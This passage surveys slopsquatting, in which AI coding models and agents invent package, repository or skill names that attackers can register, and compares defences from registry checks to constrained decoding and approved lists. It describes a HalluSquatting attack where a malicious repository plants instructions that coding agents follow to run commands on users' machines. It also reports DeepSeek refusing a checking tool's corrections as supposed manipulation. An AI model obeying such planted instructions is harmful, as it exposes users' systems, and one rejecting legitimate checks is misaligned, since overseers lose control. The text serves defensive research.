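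Agents routinely install missing packages. In an example from TrendAI, OpenAI's Deep Research wrote a small web application that crashed because a module was missing. The model recommended a package to fix this, but the installation failed because PyPI had no such package. A person ran the install command in this case, but TrendAI warns that OpenAI's coding agent Codex can run `pip install` itself in its automatic mode.

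However, an agent can search the web, consult documentation and test its code, all of which might reveal that a package does not exist. In 2025, TrendAI tested how much this helps. It first gave 100 web-development tasks to 11 models without such tools, then gave the ten tasks that had produced the most invented packages to three coding agents. Claude Code and Codex invented roughly half as many packages as the plain models. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, did better still when TrendAI connected it to web search and up-to-date documentation, but it still invented some packages.

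The size of the improvement is uncertain. TrendAI selected the tasks on which the plain models had done worst, so some improvement was likely on a second attempt even without better tools. The tasks were also unusual, because a model had written them with instructions to require several libraries released within the past year, and some of the libraries the tasks required were missing from PyPI. In three of the five examples of agents' mistakes that TrendAI prints, the task had named every missing package. The agents in those cases accepted a false request rather than inventing a package for an ordinary one, but an attacker who had registered the name would benefit either way.

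The same weakness affects other things that agents download. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied HalluSquatting, their name for an attack that exploits invented code repositories. A GitHub address contains the names of the project and its owner, but users often give an agent only the project's name. The agent's model then has to supply the owner and may guess wrong, especially for a recent project. An attacker who has registered the wrong address can put instructions there. If the agent follows them, the attacker can make it run commands on the user's computer.

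The researchers carried out the full attack against six coding assistants: Cursor, Cursor's command-line version, Gemini CLI, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot and Cline. They made 20 attempts for each combination of assistant and attack, and success rates ranged from 20% to 65%. Even a 20% success rate would be useful to an attacker who targeted a popular project. But all the attacks used the same recent repository, so the rates may be much lower for older projects, whose owners the models are more likely to identify correctly.

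Spira and colleagues also attacked three general-purpose assistants, OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, by registering skills that the assistants' models had invented. The attacks succeeded in 40% to 100% of attempts, with ten attempts each. Fake skills are especially convenient for attackers because assistants install skills to follow the instructions they contain.

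## Which defences work, and where do they fail?

Several defences make models invent far fewer packages, and one removes all invented names from install commands. Defences that rely on the registry do little once an attacker has registered a name, because the registry then lists the malicious package like any other. Developers need stricter measures to keep out a newly registered malicious package, such as a list of reviewed packages, but these slow them down or limit their choices.

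### Checking whether the package exists

The usual advice is to look up a suggested package in the registry before installing it. This does not stop an attacker who has already registered the name, and if nobody has, the installation would fail anyway. The check is still worth making because it keeps invented names out of project files and agents' instructions, where they would become dangerous if an attacker later registered them.

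A package that exists can also be the wrong one. In *Slopsquatting: checking that the package exists is not a defence*, the developer Tim Schipper (2026) gives the example of `tabula`. A model asked for a Python tool that extracts tables from PDF files may recommend `pip install tabula`. That package is on PyPI, but it formats text tables rather than reading PDFs, and its last release was in November 2012. The right package is `tabula-py`.

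The check can also raise false alarms. Schipper looked up 34 package names from install commands that coding agents on one laptop had proposed in August 2026. The only one missing from the registries was Schipper's own unpublished package, which worked. An early version of the lookup script also picked up three ordinary words from the agents' prose, including "both" and "installation", and the registries had a package for each.

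Raj and Sahu report that 90 of the 179 suspicious recommendations in their tests named packages that were already on PyPI. They describe these as squats or low-quality lookalikes that an existence check would miss. The true number is probably much smaller because their program also collects names from import statements. Of the 90 warnings, 54 concern six names, such as PIL and faiss, that code correctly uses to import well-known packages.

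### Retraining the model or adding to its prompt

If a model invents fewer package names, its users are safer even from names that attackers have already registered, because the model recommends those names less often. Spracklen and colleagues tested three ways to make two small open models, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and CodeLlama 7B, invent fewer names.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds looked-up information to the prompt. The researchers had a model write questions that each of 20,000 popular PyPI packages could help answer, producing 65,000 short statements about what packages are for. Their program added the five most relevant statements to each prompt. For self-refinement, they asked the model whether the packages it had named were valid. If it rejected any, they had it answer again without them, up to five times. For fine-tuning, they trained the models further on 560,000 earlier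 responses, after filtering out the invented names.

| Invented names (%) | No defence | RAG | Self-refinement | Fine-tuning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder | 16.14 | 12.24 | 13.04 | 2.66 | 2.40 |
| CodeLlama | 26.28 | 13.40 | 25.51 | 10.27 | 9.32 |

RAG halved CodeLlama's rate but cut DeepSeek's by only a quarter. Self-refinement barely helped CodeLlama, which tends to call any package valid.

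Fine-tuning worked best by a wide margin, but it halved DeepSeek's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, from 51.4% to 25.3%. CodeLlama's score fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. The researchers note that 25.3% is still comparable to models such as Mistral 7B, but a developer who chose DeepSeek for its coding ability would be unlikely to accept such a loss. One likely cause is that the training responses were lists of packages rather than programs. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later found that the fine-tuned models also followed instructions less well and often ignored the required answer format.

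Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, tried to get the benefit of fine-tuning without this damage. In their method, adaptive unlearning, the model answers programming prompts and a program looks up every package it names in a copy of PyPI's list. The program then sorts the tokens in each answer (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) into real package names, invented package names and everything else. Training adjusts the model to minimize

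L = L_real + 1.25 × L_invented + L_other

L_real falls as the model gives real package names a higher probability. L_invented rises with the probability the model gives invented names, relative to a reference version of the model. L_other keeps the rest of the answer close to what the model would have written before this training. An early version of the method lacked L_other, and the model's coding ability dropped severely.

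When a prompt stops producing invented package names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and training continues on the new wording. Rewording makes it harder for the model to learn only how to answer particular prompts.

For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the hallucination rate fell from 21.23% to 2.56%, and the average score on four coding tests rose from 67.0% to 68.6%. For a 16-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 27.75% to 6.13%, but the coding average dropped by 4.2 points. The researchers trained on only 20 prompts, chosen because they produced many invented names, and tested on 40 variants of those same prompts. The models clearly learned more than the exact wording, but these results are weak evidence of how they would handle unrelated tasks.

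Adaptive unlearning treats every registered name as real. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the training rewards the model for recommending it, and nothing in the process reveals the mistake. The researchers call this oracle poisoning and recommend training with a copy of the registry checked for such packages. Only about 1% of the invented names that Churilov followed were registered within six months, so accidental poisoning is probably rare. An attacker who expected a company to use the method could still poison the training deliberately.

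### Intervening while the model writes

PackMonitor, Liu and colleagues' tool, limits what a model can write without changing the model itself. A model generates text by choosing one token at a time from many candidates. Once it has begun a `pip install` command inside a block of code, PackMonitor rules out every token that cannot lead to a name on a list of allowed packages. If the list contained only `numpy` and `pandas`, a model that had written `num` would have to complete `numpy`.

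Researchers tested PackMonitor on five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a list of all 706,618 names on PyPI. Without a defence, the models invented between 3.25% and 8.39% of the packages they recommended. PackMonitor reduced this to zero, but responses took 7% to 28% longer on average.

The zero means only that every package in a `pip install` command was on the list, not that it was safe or suited the task. PyPI's full list includes `tabula`, and it would include any malicious package that an attacker had registered before the researchers copied the list. An older list would keep out recent malicious packages, but also recent legitimate ones. A short list of reviewed packages would give a much stronger guarantee.

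PackMonitor also does not intervene in import statements or ordinary prose, so a developer can still find an invented package name there and install it by hand. It has to change the probabilities from which the model chooses each token, which most users of commercial models cannot do.

Other methods change how a model chooses its tokens and don't use a list of packages. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Olatunji and colleagues, August 2026) compared seven defences on eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Without a defence, the models invented 24.7% of the packages they recommended in Python. The rate fell to 11.5% with RAG, 19.0% with self-refinement and 19.3% when the models always chose the most likely token. It rose to 32.3% with DoLa, which compares the predictions of a model's earlier and later layers to bring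 out factual knowledge.

DoLa's effect varied widely between models, which the average does not show. In Python, it raised the hallucination rate from 35.6% to 87.3% for one DeepSeek model and from 12.6% to 79.2% for the other, but lowered it for five of the other six models. In JavaScript, RAG made seven of the eight models worse and raised the average rate by 12.7 points. The researchers suspect that the cause was the npm package index they used or the way they searched it. A team that adopts either method therefore needs to test it on its own model and programming language.

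Djire and colleagues also corrected an error in how earlier evaluations counted invented names. Modules such as `os` and `math` come with Python, so PyPI doesn't list them, and a simple lookup counts them as inventions. Without the correction, the measured rate would have been 32.3% instead of 24.7% with no defence, and 14.3% instead of 11.5% with RAG, which would have overstated RAG's benefit by almost five percentage points. The error does not affect Churilov's rates for the 2026 models, because none of the names counted there was a built-in module.

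Another test used prompts containing made-up package names. Hallucination rates rose by up to 45 percentage points, and RAG and self-refinement remained more effective than methods that only change how the model chooses tokens.

### Checking before installation

The software that runs a coding agent can also enforce checks that the model cannot skip. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) presents a tool that intercepts an agent's changes to the file that lists a project's required packages. YUL looks up each package and blocks the change if a package does not exist or the agent has chosen an outdated version. It then reports the problem to the agent, which tries again. When the researchers told Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without looking it up, YUL blocked the change.

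That was a single demonstration. The main experiment measured how often agents chose outdated versions. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 29% of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. With YUL, they ended on the latest release in 93% and 96% of such runs, respectively. DeepSeek sometimes treated YUL's corrections as an attempt to manipulate it, and in two runs it never accepted them.

YUL accepts a malicious package as soon as it exists. It also allows install commands that don't specify a version, such as `npm install react`, because these fetch the latest release anyway. Requiring the latest release could help a different kind of attacker, who takes over a popular package and publishes malware as its newest version.

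Spira and colleagues propose that the agent's software block any download until the agent has searched for the item. In their tests, searching substantially reduced the number of invented addresses. But a search can lead an agent to a malicious package with convincing documentation, like those in the PromptMink campaign.

Some detectors look for suspicious signs in existing packages. Raj and Sahu trained one on ten features of a package's name and registry entry. Two of them, the number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link, accounted for 82% of the signal, and a handwritten rule based on two features did just as well. An attacker can add a second maintainer and a GitHub link in minutes. Raj and Sahu also gave the model writing the code a second attempt, then passed failures to a stronger model. This produced code that the detector accepted for 76% of 300 prompts, a third of which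 were adversarial. The rest would have ended with a warning not to install.

The detector in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) also uses a package's age and number of releases, and it gives a probability instead of a yes or no. In 1,734 pieces of Python code from six models, this information led to ten warnings that a registry lookup would have missed. All ten were about the same two packages, and the detector estimated the risk at about 30%. The researchers do not call either package malicious, and both may be legitimate new projects. Neither was in a public database of known malware, so a tool that blocks only known malware would have let both through.

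Companies also use more general protections that do not depend on recognizing a model's mistake.

| Measure | Effect on a newly registered malicious package | Cost or objection |
|---|---|---|
| Approved list: developers can install only reviewed packages | Stops it unless a reviewer approves it by mistake | Somebody must maintain the list, and developers must wait for additions |
| Private mirror: developers install from the company's own server | Stops it only if the server holds nothing but approved packages | The company must run the server, and one that fetches any package on request gives no protection |
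| Lock file: the project records the exact version of every package | Does not stop the first installation, and makes later ones repeat it | Old versions keep their known flaws until somebody updates them |
| Waiting period: the package manager refuses very recent releases | Stops it for the length of the period | Security fixes arrive late too |
| Malware blocklist: a program checks each package against known malware | Stops it only after somebody has identified it as malicious | New malware gets through |
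| Sandbox: the agent works in an isolated environment | Lets it run but limits what it can reach | Anything inside, including passwords, is still exposed |

A list of approved packages offers the strongest protection, because slopsquatting depends on somebody installing a package that nobody has examined. But Spracklen and colleagues call such lists "blunt and reactive", since they need constant checking and updating. A list that admitted any package with enough downloads could also have let in Lanyado's empty `huggingface-cli`.

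A waiting period works best against malware that researchers find within days. A slopsquatter can register a name and leave it alone for months while models keep recommending it, so the delay helps only if somebody inspects the package in the meantime. Lock files protect a project that already uses the right package from unexpected changes to it, but they cannot correct a wrong choice of package.

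### What registries can do

A registry can block an invented name from being registered, which protects all its users. PyPI's list of prohibited names and its rule on variant spellings already block more than half of the names that Churilov reported. The spelling rule causes developers little trouble, but it catches only the simplest variants.

Package registries can't practically block every name that models invent, because there are too many. Blocking only the names that all five models in Churilov's study invented is more realistic. But these names may also appeal to honest developers, who would then have to choose others.

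After removing malware, npm can put a placeholder under the package's name so that nobody else can register it. This protects developers only after someone has discovered the attack. The placeholder also lets the install command succeed, so a developer may not notice that the model recommended the wrong package.

Researchers and companies can register invented names before attackers do, as Charlie Eriksen of Aikido did with `react-codeshift`. The protection lasts only as long as the owner keeps the account secure. Spracklen and colleagues decided against publishing even empty packages under invented names because they thought it would mislead users, waste the registry's resources and possibly break its rules.

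Registries could use their logs of failed requests to decide which names to protect first. Unlike laboratory tests, these logs show what people and agents try to install. But they may also reveal the names of companies' private packages, so a registry would have to guard the logs closely.

Registries also need a way for outsiders to report invented names. When Churilov had a list of them ready, npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports, and its support site directed them to a bug-bounty programme unsuited to academic findings. The npm names went to Socket instead.
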